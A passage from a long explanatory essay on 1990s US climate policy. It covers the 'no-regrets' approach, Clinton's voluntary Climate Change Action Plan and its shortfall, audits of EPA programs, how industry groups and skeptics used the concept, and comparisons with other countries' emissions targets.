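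The objection doesn't justify their conclusion that governments should adopt only no-regrets measures, which for them meant mostly deregulation. If Kyoto fails the cost-benefit test, that is a reason to reject Kyoto, but a small carbon tax or a research program has to be tested separately, with its own costs. In Kolstad's basic run of DICE, Nordhaus's own model, the best policy for 1995 was an emissions cut of about 7 percent, even though every cut in that model reduces output. A reader who rejects Kyoto because of Nordhaus's work has a similar reason to accept a modest cut.

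Adler and colleagues also had a better reason to doubt small measures, which was that other countries might not join in. One country's cuts do less good if emissions elsewhere keep rising, so E depends partly on diplomacy. In the volume edited by Nakicenovic and colleagues, Stephen Peck and Thomas Teisberg modeled a world in which only the industrialized countries cut emissions and counted only the damage to themselves. Global emissions were close to what they would have been with no policy, but the best carbon tax for those countries still began at $5 to $10 a ton. The exact figure means little, because Peck and Teisberg deliberately chose a damage curve steep enough to make significant cuts worthwhile. A gentler curve would give a lower tax, but under the cost-benefit test the best tax falls to zero only if a country expects its cuts to prevent no damage.

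## What did voluntary measures achieve under Clinton?

Voluntary measures probably slowed the growth of American emissions a little in the 1990s, but fell far short of holding emissions at their 1990 level. President Bill Clinton had set that goal in April 1993, accepting the kind of target the Bush administration had refused. After Congress rejected an energy tax, he tried to reach the goal mostly with voluntary measures that saved money, which Bush's officials had also favored.

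### A target and a failed tax

In his Earth Day speech on April 21, 1993, Clinton committed the country to returning its greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000. He also promised that emissions would keep falling afterward, according to Hecht and Tirpak, but environmental groups noticed that he gave no figure for the later years. The pledge turned the treaty's vague aim into a definite national goal, though it was no more legally binding than the treaty's wording.

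Two months earlier, Clinton had proposed a tax on the energy content of fuels, measured in British thermal units (BTUs). Unlike a voluntary program, a tax also applies to people who would not choose to take part. It was mainly meant to reduce the federal deficit, and Dower and Morgenstern (1998) note in *Energy taxation in the United States* that the administration did not design it only to cut emissions.

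The tax's rates were poorly suited to climate policy. Reason's *Taxes* (1993) gives them as 60 cents per million BTUs for oil and 26 cents for coal, natural gas, nuclear and hydroelectric power. It describes the lower rate for coal and gas as favoring Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, and Thomas McLarty, the White House chief of staff and a former natural-gas executive. Coal emits about 26 kilograms of carbon per million BTUs, compared with about 20 for oil and 14.5 for gas. The tax would therefore have come to roughly $10 per ton of carbon for coal, $18 for gas and $30 for oil, making it lowest on the fuel that emits the most carbon for its energy. Nuclear and hydroelectric plants, which burn no fossil fuel, would have paid the same rate as coal plants. The EPA expected the tax to reduce pollution by only tenths of a percent.

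The House passed a version in May, but the tax failed in the Senate in June because David Boren of Oklahoma and other Democrats from energy-producing states opposed it. Congress settled for an extra 4.3 cents a gallon on transport fuels. The EPA estimated that the original tax would have done little to meet Clinton's target, so its defeat can't explain much of the later shortfall. But after losing a hard fight over a small tax, the administration built its climate plan mainly from programs that needed money from Congress but no new powers.

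### The Climate Change Action Plan

Clinton released *The Climate Change Action Plan* on October 19, 1993. Officials expected emissions to reach 1,568 million metric tons in 2000 without it, counting every gas as the equivalent weight of carbon. The plan was supposed to cut that by 109 million tons, to 1,459 million, just under the 1990 level. Its technical supplement specifies that the goal was for net emissions, after subtracting the carbon that forests and other sinks absorb. Carbon dioxide emissions would still rise by about 2 percent, and cuts in other gases would make up the difference.

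The 109 million tons came from about 50 measures, none of them large. Better household appliances, through partnerships with manufacturers and tighter standards, would save about 12 million tons. A program for efficient industrial motors would save about 9 million. Other measures encouraged employers to offer cash in place of free parking, farmers to use less fertilizer, and chemical companies to stop releasing a potent greenhouse gas produced in making refrigerants. *Watching Washington in Search of Solutions* (1993), in Oil & Gas Journal, reported that these were voluntary actions and "not the mandates industry had feared", and that 61 electric utilities had pledged to cut their emissions. The Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that opposed emissions rules, applauded the approach in its *1993 GCC Climate Watch Bulletin Vol. 1 Issue 10* (1993).

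The administration expected the plan to pay for itself. Nagusky (1997) reports in *Global Climate Change*, a paper for the Regulatory Assistance Project, that the government proposed to spend $1.9 billion and expected companies and households to invest $60 billion. It expected them to save about $60 billion on energy in the short term and another $207 billion over the long term. By those figures, the plan as a whole was a no-regrets policy. Several of its programs, including Green Lights, were Bush programs with more money.

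Unlike Bush, Clinton had an emissions target and had promised to revise his plan every two years. If the government fell behind, it could add measures at each review, so the plan's list of measures was in principle a minimum.

### Why emissions kept rising

In new forecasts published in July 1997, the administration expected the plan to cut emissions in 2000 by 76 million tons instead of 109 million. Its estimate of emissions without the plan had also risen by 157 million tons. As a result, it now expected emissions in 2000 to be about 188 million tons, or 13 percent, above their 1990 level.

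The result was slightly worse. According to the 2006 edition of the EPA's national inventory, emissions rose 14.3 percent, from about 6.1 billion metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent in 1990 to just under 7 billion in 2000. These totals include carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide and three kinds of fluorinated gas, but not CFCs. They are larger than the plan's figures mainly because the plan counted tons of carbon, each of which makes 3.67 tons of carbon dioxide, and they don't subtract what forests absorb. In 1993 officials had expected emissions to rise about 7 percent without new measures, which is half the increase that occurred with the plan in place.

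In the 1997 revision, the plan's expected savings fell by 33 million tons, while the forecast of emissions without the plan rose by 157 million. By this rough division, the higher forecast accounts for more than four-fifths of the gap between what the administration promised in 1993 and what it expected in 1997.

Economic growth helped raise the forecast, and the administration named it as a main cause of the failure. Nagusky adds that oil was cheaper than expected and the country was losing forest faster. The 157 million tons include the effects of all these factors, so the figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

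Cheap fuel was a particular problem for a plan made of no-regrets measures because it encourages people to use more energy and makes saving energy less profitable. Some measures therefore stop paying for themselves just when emissions are rising. The clearest example is transport. Cars had met the 1975 fuel economy standards by 1985, but low gasoline prices and demand for more powerful vehicles then pushed emissions up. Nagusky writes that the administration convened talks on tougher standards that ended without agreement.

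Congress also gave some of the programs less money than the administration asked for, and others none. The cuts did real damage, but even if they caused every lost ton, full funding would have recovered only 33 million tons of a gap of about 190 million. Some of the loss was surely due to the measures themselves, which had been achieving less than the EPA projected.

### Would it have happened anyway?

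An energy-saving program gets credit for a reduction only if the company would not have made it otherwise. This is a serious problem for no-regrets measures in particular, because the more profitable a measure is, the more likely it is that the company would have taken it anyway.

The GAO, Congress's auditing agency, examined four EPA programs in 1997. The table shows yearly emissions reductions in millions of tons of carbon equivalent. The methane figures include only the reductions that the EPA attributed to its own program.

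| Program | Reported by 1996 | Projected for 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Green Lights | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Source reduction and recycling | 0.9–2.4 (1995) | 4.1–8.9 |
| Coalbed methane | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| State and local outreach | 0.8 | 1.7 |

To meet these projections, the four programs together would have had to achieve about three and a half times as much in 2000 as they had reported so far. The auditors found that only the methane projection was consistent with experience. The EPA replied that its programs were improving. Companies that joined Green Lights in 1995 did beat their two-year goal, which no earlier group had done.

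Green Lights was the best known of the four. By February 1997 it had 2,308 participants, who had promised to upgrade the lighting in 6 billion square feet, about 9 percent of the national total. They had finished 1.3 billion. Those who had been in the program for five years had upgraded 34 percent of their suitable space, although they had promised to upgrade 90 percent.

Some of this would have happened without the EPA. A federal survey in 1992, early in the program, found that 43 percent of commercial floor space already had features such as occupancy sensors or time clocks. Participants had also collected $143 million in rebates from electric utilities. About a quarter of participants were companies that made, sold or installed lighting, and they had little need for the government to explain its benefits. However, they accounted for only about 6 percent of the reported reductions. The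 auditors interviewed seven organizations that had completed the program, and five said they would have made some or all of the upgrades anyway.

All seven also said the program had helped, and several valued the EPA's data because it didn't come from a lamp vendor. The agency argued that its information had also influenced companies that never joined, and that their unreported savings probably offset any exaggeration in the savings it claimed. That could be true, but neither the seven interviews nor the EPA's own data could confirm it, because the agency had measured neither the savings it missed nor the ones it wrongly claimed.

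Most of the reductions claimed for state and local outreach came from a project with hardware stores, for which the auditors had something closer to an experiment. Stores received displays that explained the benefits of energy-saving products. EPA officials first assumed that the displays would lead 8 million households to cut their energy use by 10 percent, then lowered the figure to 5 percent to be cautious. The auditors found no analysis behind either number. When the stores' trade association compared participating stores with others, it found no overall difference in sales. The auditors checked 31 product lines and found that sales of 17 grew faster at the stores without the displays. Too few stores responded for the comparison to prove that the project failed, but it does not support the claim that the project saved 0.7 million tons.

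The methane program has the most believable numbers, because the EPA tried to work out what would have happened without the program. In 1996, coal mines captured enough methane to avoid 2.7 million tons of emissions. The agency attributed 60 percent of this to other causes, chiefly the Energy Policy Act of 1992. Mining companies had been reluctant to capture methane because neighboring landowners might claim to own it, and the act let them sell the gas and hold the disputed money in escrow. By the EPA's estimate, removing this legal obstacle did more than the program's outreach, which accounted for 1.1 million tons.

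### The voluntary register

The 1992 act also set up a public register where companies could record their reductions. For 1995, they reported 184 million metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, about 3 percent of national emissions. That looks much more impressive than the EPA programs' results, but GAO's *Department of Energy* (1998) gives several reasons not to read it as a fall in emissions.

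The Energy Department, which ran the register, checked the arithmetic but not whether the reductions had taken place. Two companies could report the same reduction. If an office installed better lights, for example, both the office and the utility that burned less coal as a result could claim the savings. Companies could also report on single projects and measure them against their own estimates of what they would otherwise have emitted. If a power station's emissions rose from 100 tons in 1990 to 110 tons, its owner could still report a 10-ton reduction if it estimated that emissions would have reached 120 tons without new equipment.

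The EPA had wanted companies to report emissions from their whole business and compare them with past levels. The Energy Department thought strict rules would discourage companies from taking part, a fair concern for a voluntary scheme that attracted only 142 reports for 1995. Of the projects whose owners gave a reason, 100 were responses to legal requirements and eight were plant closings. The rest were marked "voluntary", which could include ordinary business decisions. Some companies told the auditors they wanted a record in case a future law rewarded early cuts, so part of the register's appeal came from the prospect of regulation.

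### Were no-regrets measures enough?

By 1996 the administration had concluded that the voluntary approach would not work for the next treaty. Timothy Wirth, the undersecretary of state for global affairs, announced in July that the United States would seek binding targets, and in December the government acknowledged in a paper that the existing treaty's non-binding aim was not working. But American negotiators rejected any target before 2010, and the administration's 1997 report kept the same basic approach at home. Outsiders had already proposed additions to the plan. In *Bridging the Gap*, Geller, DeCicco and colleagues (1994) offered six further initiatives that they thought would return emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. Whether the plan met its target does not settle whether it made measures like these harder to adopt.

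The no-regrets measures the government adopted would have missed the target even if they had worked perfectly. According to the 1997 forecast, the country needed to cut about 266 million tons, almost two and a half times what the plan had promised.

It is harder to say whether a more complete set of no-regrets measures would have been enough. After five years, Green Lights participants had not upgraded the lighting in most of their suitable space. Many profitable savings were therefore still available, and mandatory standards might have achieved more of them. But even under the Office of Technology Assessment's 1991 "no-cost" package, carbon dioxide emissions would have risen by 15 percent by 2015.

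## How did industry groups and climate skeptics use the phrase?

Industry groups used no-regrets reasoning to oppose emissions targets, but their main public statements don't contain the phrase. Free-market writers used it more often, and some redefined it. By 1997, opponents of the Kyoto Protocol held three positions. The Global Climate Coalition, the business group that had applauded Clinton's voluntary plan, wanted the government to stick to voluntary, cost-effective measures. Writers at the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) argued that a true no-regrets policy meant less regulation. Others saw no need for any climate treaty or policy.

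In 1992, these positions led to different conclusions about the climate treaty. The coalition endorsed the treaty that Bush had signed, while the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) had tried to dissuade his administration from signing it, according to CEI's *Testimony before the Committee on Small Business, Hearing on the Kyoto Protocol*. People often conflate the positions because all of them later led to opposition to Kyoto.

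### Voluntary measures without targets

The coalition represented carmakers, electric utilities, manufacturers, and oil and mining companies. When its chairman, Michael Baroody, endorsed the treaty in September 1992, he told the Senate he was "deeply concerned" about how governments would interpret it (Climate Files' *1992 GCC UN Framework Convention on Climate Change Statement*).

On March 1, 1993, Baroody told a House subcommittee that any national plan should avoid targets and timetables, which he called "command and control measures", according to the Global Climate Coalition's *Ill-Considered Climate Change Policies Could Hurt Competitiveness and Environment Says Industry Group* (1993). He saw no reason to restructure the plan Bush had published in December, and said officials could update it with new laws and voluntary action by industry. He expected significant reductions from the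 Energy Policy Act, the Clean Air Act amendments and Green Lights.

"Command and control" usually means that a regulator tells companies what equipment to install or how much each plant may emit. A national target doesn't require this, since a government can try to meet it with a tax, tradable permits or voluntary programs, as Clinton did later that year. Baroody's stronger objection was cost. He cited studies finding that holding emissions to their 1988 level by 2010 could reduce national output by 1.5 to 2 percent and eliminate as many as 500,000 jobs. The Congressional Budget Office made a similar estimate in 1990, but for cuts made ten years sooner, and it expected slower cuts to cost less.

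In August the coalition sent journalists a weaker argument. The administration had estimated that its proposed action would cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1.4 percent of the world total. The Global Climate Coalition (1993) replied that the effect would be a small fraction of 1 percent, because most carbon dioxide comes from natural sources. But oceans and plants absorb about as much as those sources release. Human emissions cause the buildup, so they are the better basis for comparison.

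When Clinton's plan appeared that autumn, the coalition supported it. Baroody's successor, Jerry Jasinowski, called it "a balanced approach" and "clearly superior" to command-and-control policies, according to the Global Climate Coalition's *Coalition Supports Voluntary Approach, Calls for Sound Science in Climate Change Policy* (1993). Business would support the measures as far as they were cost-effective and based on sound science. He still rejected "rigid targets and timetables", although the plan aimed to return emissions to 1990 levels by 2000.

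Jasinowski also objected to two parts of the plan that could have led to stronger measures: an evaluation of the programs in the fall of 1994, and a task force that would recommend a strategy for the years after 2000 by the end of 1994. He fairly pointed out that many of the programs would barely have begun by then. He also thought it "premature" to settle on a later strategy before the science and economics were better understood. These reviews were the government's chance to add to its list of measures. By supporting the list but opposing the plans for what came next, the coalition treated it more like an upper limit.

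In an undated position statement, the Global Climate Coalition called for near-term programs that were "comprehensive, flexible and cost-effective". It favored voluntary initiatives, energy-efficient technology and programs with "multiple benefits", including economic growth and better health. These positions resemble the Bush administration's three principles, which Hecht and Tirpak list as no regrets, the comprehensive approach and voluntary action. The main difference is that the coalition used "cost-effective" in place of "no regrets".

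A cost-effective measure is the cheapest way to reach a given goal and, unlike a no-regrets measure, may have a large net cost. Because the coalition rejected any goal for emissions, its members had no common standard for deciding which measures were cost-effective. The position statement also supports programs that can change "as more scientific and economic information becomes available", which is hard to reconcile with Jasinowski's objection to planning for the years after 2000.

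By January 1997 the Clinton administration had accepted binding limits in principle and proposed a draft for the Kyoto talks. In a statement from the Global Climate Coalition (1997), its executive director, John Shlaes, urged the administration "to look before it leaps". He noted that officials had committed themselves to targets before finishing their own economic analysis, even though they had suggested that cutting emissions would cost nothing. His complaint proved justified that July, when the administration gave up on producing the economic model it had promised for more than a year, according to Senator Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican.

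The phrase "no regrets" does not appear in the two 1993 press releases, the position statement or the 1997 statement. The coalition could easily have borrowed it, since White House officials had used it openly and Gray and Rivkin had put it in the title of their article. The coalition's reasons for choosing other words aren't documented.

### What counts as "drastic"?

Skeptics often cited a short article from April 1991, "What To Do About Greenhouse Warming: Look Before You Leap", because Roger Revelle was one of its authors. Revelle, an oceanographer, had started the measurements of carbon dioxide in the air and had taught Al Gore at Harvard. His coauthors were the physicist S. Fred Singer and Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute. The article concluded that the science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". A passage quoted by May (2020) in *Roger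 Revelle*, a post on a skeptic's blog, warns that hasty and "especially, unilateral" steps could lead to job losses and worsen poverty without being effective.

The article attracted little attention until the journalist Gregg Easterbrook used it in July 1992 to question Gore's account of what he had learned from Revelle. Gore was about to become the Democratic candidate for vice president. Revelle had died a year earlier, and people who had known him began to dispute how much of the article was his.

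In *The Revelle-Gore Story*, Singer says that he and Revelle agreed over breakfast at a conference in February 1990 to write the article. By his account, he wrote the drafts, and a year later they spent about two hours going over the proofs, on which Revelle had marked changes. But Revelle's secretary, Christa Beran, said in a 1993 affidavit that Revelle, who was recovering from heart surgery and an infection, had been "very reluctant to be involved" and that she had not seen him review any text before Singer's visit. *If Richard Lindzen shows up at your door, slam it* (Rabett, 2007), a blog post hostile to Singer, quotes her affidavit and a letter in which two of Revelle's colleagues wrote that Singer had added Revelle's name "as a courtesy" after Revelle agreed to review the manuscript. *Let Roger Revelle Speak for Himself* (Munk and Frieman, 1992) gives the two colleagues' objections to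 the use of the article.

Justin Lancaster, a former associate of Revelle, claimed that Singer had listed Revelle as an author over Revelle's objections. Singer sued him for libel in 1993. Lancaster settled the case in 1994 by signing a full retraction, which he later withdrew. During the suit, Singer's lawyers found a draft letter in which Lancaster had written that Revelle "probably agreed with the overall thrust of the article". The evidence suggests that Singer did most of the writing and that Revelle accepted the main conclusion, perhaps without much enthusiasm.

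The conclusion depends on what "drastic" meant. Revelle's daughter, C. R. Hufbauer, wrote in the *Washington Post* in September 1992 that he had meant measures costing trillions of dollars. He still recommended "immediate prudent steps", and in private he thought a fuel tax of $1 a gallon was "eminently reasonable". That is more than twenty times the increase Congress passed in 1993. She also recalled that he had hoped to sit beside John Sununu at a White House ceremony in November 1990 to tell him "what a dim view" he took of the administration's environmental policies.

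In a 2007 interview quoted by Rabett, the MIT meteorologist Richard Lindzen summarized the article as saying that any action should be one "we can justify completely without global warming". The article objected to drastic measures, but Lindzen's summary would allow only no-regrets ones. Many policies are not drastic but still depend on global warming for part of their justification, and by his daughter's account, Revelle supported some of them.

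### A higher bar than no-regrets

William Niskanen, chairman of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group in Washington, used the phrase in his September 1997 testimony to Congress, *Economic Issues Bearing on the Decisions Affecting a Global Warming Treaty* (Niskanen 1997). He endorsed three steps that William Nordhaus had recommended in 1990: improving knowledge, developing technology, and promoting "no regret" policies that were likely to be worthwhile on other grounds. In an essay published that fall, he gave the example of restraining tropical deforestation.

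Niskanen treated these steps as the limit for the time being. His essay, excerpted in Bradley (2018), *William Niskanen on Climate Policy*, argues that nothing learned since 1990 supported costlier measures "such as a carbon tax". But his own testimony summarizes Nordhaus's 1994 book, which put the best carbon tax at about $5.30 a ton, rising to about $10 by 2025. Nordhaus's later work therefore supported going a little beyond the three steps. Niskanen gave his own reasons for rejecting even this modest tax, including the chance that mild warming would benefit the United States and the difficulty of enforcing limits.

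His main economic argument was that emissions cuts should earn as much as other investments. He put the average return on private investment in the United States at 9 percent a year. At that rate, $1 billion grows to about $74 billion in 50 years and then yields nearly $7 billion a year, so a cut that costs $1 billion now would have to produce nearly $7 billion in annual benefits within 50 years. He thought the return on research, or on education and health in poor countries, might exceed 20 percent. At 20 percent, the required benefit is about $1,820 billion a year.

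The 20 percent figure can't be taken literally. At that rate, $1 billion would grow to about $9 trillion, more than US GDP in 1997, and nobody could keep finding investments that good on that scale. The 9 percent figure is a more serious challenge, but the result depends heavily on the rate. At 5 percent, the higher of the two rates Ha-Duong and colleagues used that year, the required benefit falls from $7 billion to about $0.6 billion a year. Niskanen's test also allows many no-regrets measures, because a typical Green Lights upgrade earned far more than 9 percent a year.

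For a treaty, Niskanen set a much higher bar. Econlib (2023) reprints seven statements that he wanted its supporters to demonstrate. They were that:

- more greenhouse gases will warm the planet;
- warming will do more harm than good;
- controlling emissions is the most efficient way to prevent it;
- early controls are better than later ones;
- governments can monitor and enforce the controls;
- governments will approve them;
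- limits on rich countries are worthwhile even if poor countries have none for several decades.

These are sensible questions, but requiring proof of every answer strongly favors inaction. If each of the seven statements had an independent 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be only about 21 percent. A treaty, like insurance, can also be worth its cost while some of the answers are uncertain.

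Niskanen expected to "know a lot more about this issue in the next 10 to 20 years". Eleven years later, in 2008, he wrote that there had been no significant increase in information, and he still opposed emissions cuts. He may simply have judged the evidence that way, but by his own account, waiting had not brought a decision any closer.

### Deregulation as a no-regrets policy

The fullest free-market program came after Kyoto, in CEI's *Greenhouse Policy Without Regrets* of July 2000. Adler and colleagues accepted the usual test for a no-regrets policy. But while the EPA had tried to overcome market failures, they thought government was the main obstacle to efficiency, so their "true 'no regrets' approach" meant fewer controls.

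They proposed to remove regulations that discouraged new technology, end energy subsidies, and deregulate electricity and transportation. Their best example was the Clean Air Act, which encourages companies to keep old power plants running by setting stricter standards for new ones. About half the plants operating in 1990 had opened before 1971. Even installing more efficient turbine blades could lead regulators to treat an old plant as a new source of pollution and subject it to a costly review. They also argued that letting pilots choose more direct routes could save up to 17 percent of the energy used per flight.

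Some of these ideas could appeal to people who wanted strict climate policy. The federal government was spending $384 million a year on fossil fuel research while warning about the effects of fossil fuels, and ending that subsidy would have saved money. Other proposals were less clearly "no regrets." If looser rules let an old plant emit more smog, the harm to people's health would count against the savings.

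Adler and colleagues conceded that their program might not "significantly reduce total greenhouse-gas emissions", but they expected it to reduce emissions per unit of output. They also argued that innovation would make later cuts cheaper if cuts proved necessary. But deregulation was also supposed to make the economy grow. If emissions per unit fell by 10 percent while output rose by 15 percent, total emissions would rise by 3.5 percent. Such a policy might well be worth adopting, but it wouldn't be a no-regrets climate measure in the usual sense, which requires it to cut emissions.

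CEI had made much the same argument in different words before Kyoto. Marlo Lewis, CEI's vice president for policy, described the possible threat of warming as a reason "to do what we ought to be doing anyway" in *Seizing the High Ground* (Lewis, 1997), a memo to opponents of the protocol. He meant lower taxes, less regulation, stronger property rights, freer trade and an end to subsidies. Baker had said almost the same thing in 1989 about planting trees and saving energy.

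### Doubts about free savings

Most no-regrets programs depended on the claim that companies and households were missing chances to save energy at a profit, and some opponents attacked that claim. In July 1997 Janet Yellen, who chaired Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, told a Senate committee that climate policy "could produce net benefits in the long run" if the government did it well. Lewis replied that Yellen had confused energy efficiency with economic efficiency. He argued that saving energy is wasteful if it uses labor and equipment worth more than the energy, and that companies don't have to be forced to save energy when doing so makes them more profitable.

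Lewis was right about the difference between the two kinds of efficiency. His second point assumes that companies notice and take every profitable opportunity, but Green Lights participants had finished far fewer upgrades than they had promised. Either the upgrades had hidden costs, as Lewis would expect, or managers were neglecting real savings.

Lewis (2000) made a stronger argument in *Precautionary Foolishness*, a speech about Kyoto. The Energy Department's forecasts already assumed that the United States and Western Europe would use 23 to 27 percent less energy per unit of output by 2020, and China 35 percent less. World carbon emissions were still expected to be 40 percent above their 1990 level by 2010, because economies would grow faster than efficiency improved. This shows that ordinary progress in efficiency would not meet Kyoto's limits, though not that further savings would be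 expensive. At Cato, VanDoren (1999) argued in *The Costs of Reducing Carbon Emissions* that even the low costs forecast by the administration were too high for the small amount of warming the protocol would prevent.

Lewis could accept a no-regrets policy that did very little because he thought economic growth was the best protection against any disaster. Doubts about free savings were more awkward for the Clinton administration, which had relied on those savings to make its targets look cheap.

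### Opposition to any treaty

No-regrets measures were irrelevant to people who thought warming was harmless or unproven. In February 1990 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, praised Bush for his caution and his support for research, and called it "very premature" to propose severe limits on fossil fuels. In 1992 Richard Lindzen wrote in *Regulation*, the Cato Institute's magazine, that he could find "no substantive basis" for the popular warming scenarios and that, according to many studies, adapting would pose little difficulty. Just after Kyoto, Cato published an article in which Jerry Taylor, its director of natural resource studies, called the case for a treaty "shockingly weak".

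Lewis urged opponents to take this position openly. In his memo he recommended attacking the treaty as "an intrinsically bad idea" and a "power grab", and he warned that arguing over details would concede the main point. He also distrusted the voluntary programs that the coalition had welcomed as an alternative to targets, because he thought they would lead to targets. He saw the 1992 treaty as the first stage of a plan that would move from voluntary action to mandatory limits for rich countries, and then to limits for everyone.

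### The Byrd–Hagel resolution

On July 25, 1997, less than five months before Kyoto, the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution introduced by Hagel and Robert Byrd, a Democrat from West Virginia. The resolution had no legal force, but the administration could hardly ignore it, because a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. The senators resolved that the United States should not sign any agreement that limited rich countries' emissions without also including "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same period, or any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy.

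Neither condition is a no-regrets test. The first concerns who else has to act, and a treaty could meet it while imposing large costs on everyone. The second limits costs but rules out only serious harm. A carbon tax with a small net cost would fail the no-regrets test but could still meet the Senate's conditions.

Hagel opened the debate recorded in the Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997) by arguing that excluding 130 developing countries would drive industries abroad without reducing global emissions. He predicted that China would be the largest emitter by 2015. He cited a draft study for the Energy Department, which projected that limits on six heavy industries would mainly move output, jobs and emissions to countries without limits. An article he placed in the record estimated that 250,000 American jobs would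 be lost. Unions, farm groups and manufacturers had warned his subcommittee about the cost. Hagel also thought the science was inconclusive and said that nobody should devise a solution "until you are certain that you have a problem". He went further than Baker, who had recommended some steps without waiting for certainty.

Byrd supported the same resolution for nearly the opposite reason. In passages that Lewis quotes, he called himself "a global environmentalist" and wanted every major emitter to make binding commitments "right from the start". He thought that a country's goals should depend on its level of development, and didn't expect poor countries to accept the same limits as rich ones. The resolution affirmed "the need for global action on climate change". Timothy Wirth, who was leading the administration's climate diplomacy, had already pointed out that the resolution didn't demand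 identical commitments from all countries, and suggested that the administration was acting in line with the resolution's general aims.

Skeptics disagreed about whether the unanimous Senate vote was a victory. Niskanen thought the Senate was right to oppose exemptions for poor countries, since warming was either a serious problem or it wasn't. Lewis admired the size of the vote but feared that the administration would win some concession from developing countries and leave opponents with no reason to object. The vote is weak evidence of support for no-regrets, because the senators behind it included some who doubted that there was a problem and others, like Byrd, who would have accepted binding targets in a treaty that also committed China and India.

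## Did the modest measures keep stronger ones from being adopted?

The modest measures probably didn't keep the United States from accepting a binding emissions target, because there is no good evidence that a target ever had enough support in the White House or the Senate. They may still have reduced the pressure for costlier policies. In several experiments since 2017, offering people an easy policy, or reminding them of easy steps they had already taken, made them less willing to support a harder one. In other experiments the effect was tiny or absent. Easy measures have also led to stricter ones in some countries, most clearly where a law specified in advance what would happen if the easy measures didn't achieve enough.

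### Displacement or lack of support

One explanation is that the modest measures displaced binding emissions cuts. The White House could point to efficient lighting, tree planting and the Clean Air Act, so senators, voters and foreign governments who might have insisted on a target settled for less. The rival explanation is that binding cuts lacked support anyway, and "no regrets" described whatever was left after officials ruled out everything with a net cost. Either way, the country would have ended up with cheap measures and no target, so the outcome isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

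The two explanations differ about what would have happened without the modest measures. If those measures displaced a stronger policy, that policy must have been close to adoption, and some of its supporters must have given it up because of the weaker one. Good evidence would be a letter in which a senator or official gave up the stronger policy for that reason, or a fall in support for targets soon after the administration announced its list. The declassified State Department memos end too early to provide either kind of evidence.

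The order of events fits better with the explanation that stronger measures lacked support. The White House refused to commit to a target date at Noordwijk three months before Baker named the no-regrets policy. This isn't conclusive, since Baker had already listed the measures at the start of 1989. But Sununu, Darman and Boskin would have had the same objections to a target even if Green Lights had never existed. Hecht and Tirpak trace the insistence on non-binding targets to a separate cause, Republican views about government interference in environmental regulation. If they are right, the administration would have opposed binding targets even without a list of low-cost measures.

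The Senate would have been an obstacle too. Ratifying a treaty takes 67 votes if every senator is present. Twenty-four senators had signed the April 1989 letter asking Bush to cut emissions. More must have sympathized, but the modest measures could have prevented ratification of a binding treaty only if about 43 others would otherwise have voted for one. The closest fight over a costly measure was over the 1993 energy tax. The tax failed four months before Clinton released his voluntary plan, so the plan can't have displaced it.

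The 1990 acid rain law is the best reason to doubt that Republican opposition was fixed. Bush signed it with the same chief of staff and budget director in office, and it put a binding limit on sulfur dioxide from power stations even though this cost utilities money. Jerry Taylor, the former skeptic, told Waldman and Hulac that the party could have come to accept climate change as a problem and some government responsibility for it, as it has with acid rain. Michael Oppenheimer, a Princeton scientist who observed the early climate talks, thinks Bush gave up a chance to make policy before climate science became partisan.

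William Reilly, who ran the EPA under Bush, later gave a different reason for the contrast. He recalled that the Clean Air Act had used up much of Bush's political capital. Environmental groups then attacked Bush at the 1989 Paris summit for not committing to stabilization, and he concluded that environmental policy would not win him support. If Reilly is right, adopting a costly measure against air pollution made a costly climate measure less likely, and the cheap climate measures had little to do with it.

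James Hansen, the NASA climate modeler, told Waldman and Hulac that the 1992 treaty was "exactly the right response" to what scientists had learned in the 1980s. He blamed Clinton and the younger Bush for not building on it.

### Countries that announced targets

Comparing the United States with other countries is a rough way to check whether the no-regrets policy held it back. If it did, governments that announced targets should have adopted costlier measures and done better. The table gives rounded results from the inventories that governments file under the 1992 treaty.

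| Country | Aim | Change from 1990 to 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Carbon dioxide 25–30% below 1987 by 2005 | Carbon dioxide down about 15% |
| Britain | Carbon dioxide back to its 1990 level, at first by 2005 and later by 2000 | Carbon dioxide down about 7% |
| Netherlands | Carbon dioxide 3–5% below its level around 1990 by 2000 | Carbon dioxide up about 6% |
| Japan | Carbon dioxide per person at its 1990 level by 2000 | Total carbon dioxide up about 9% |
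| Canada | All greenhouse gases except CFCs at their 1990 level by 2000 | Greenhouse gases up about 20% |
| United States | From 1993, all greenhouse gases at their 1990 level by 2000 | Greenhouse gases up 14% |

Germany had the largest fall, but much of it came from the collapse of East German industry after reunification. In the first half of the decade, emissions fell sharply in the east and hardly changed in the west. Germany was still short of its goal in 2005.

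Britain met its aim largely because newly privatized power companies replaced coal with cheap North Sea gas. They switched to make money, so the change was something like a very large no-regrets measure, though it badly hurt mining towns. The British government did adopt one measure that was harder on voters, raising fuel duty faster than inflation every year from 1993 to 1999, partly to meet its treaty commitment.

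The other three countries missed their targets. Hecht and Tirpak reported in 1995 that Japan expected its carbon dioxide emissions in 2000 to be 3.1 percent above their 1990 level. The actual increase was about three times as large. Canada is the most useful comparison with the United States because the two economies are so similar. Canada had a target several years earlier than the United States, but its emissions still grew faster.

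These results count against a simple version of the argument that modest measures displaced stronger ones, in which the United States lacked only a target. They are weaker evidence about what a binding treaty would have done, because a government that missed its own national aim faced no legal consequence. They also don't show what happens without modest measures, because Canada and Japan relied heavily on voluntary action by industry, much as Clinton did. These easy programs could have weakened support for stronger ones in all three countries.

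### The European carbon tax

Europe's attempt at a common carbon tax is a better test, because most of the governments involved had accepted targets and had not limited themselves to no-regrets measures. In 1992 the European Commission, which drafts European laws, proposed a tax based half on a fuel's carbon content and half on its energy content. The tax would start at the equivalent of $3 per barrel of oil and rise by $1 a year to $10 in 2000. The final rate for oil was equivalent to about $77 per ton of carbon, by the Congressional Budget Office's figures.

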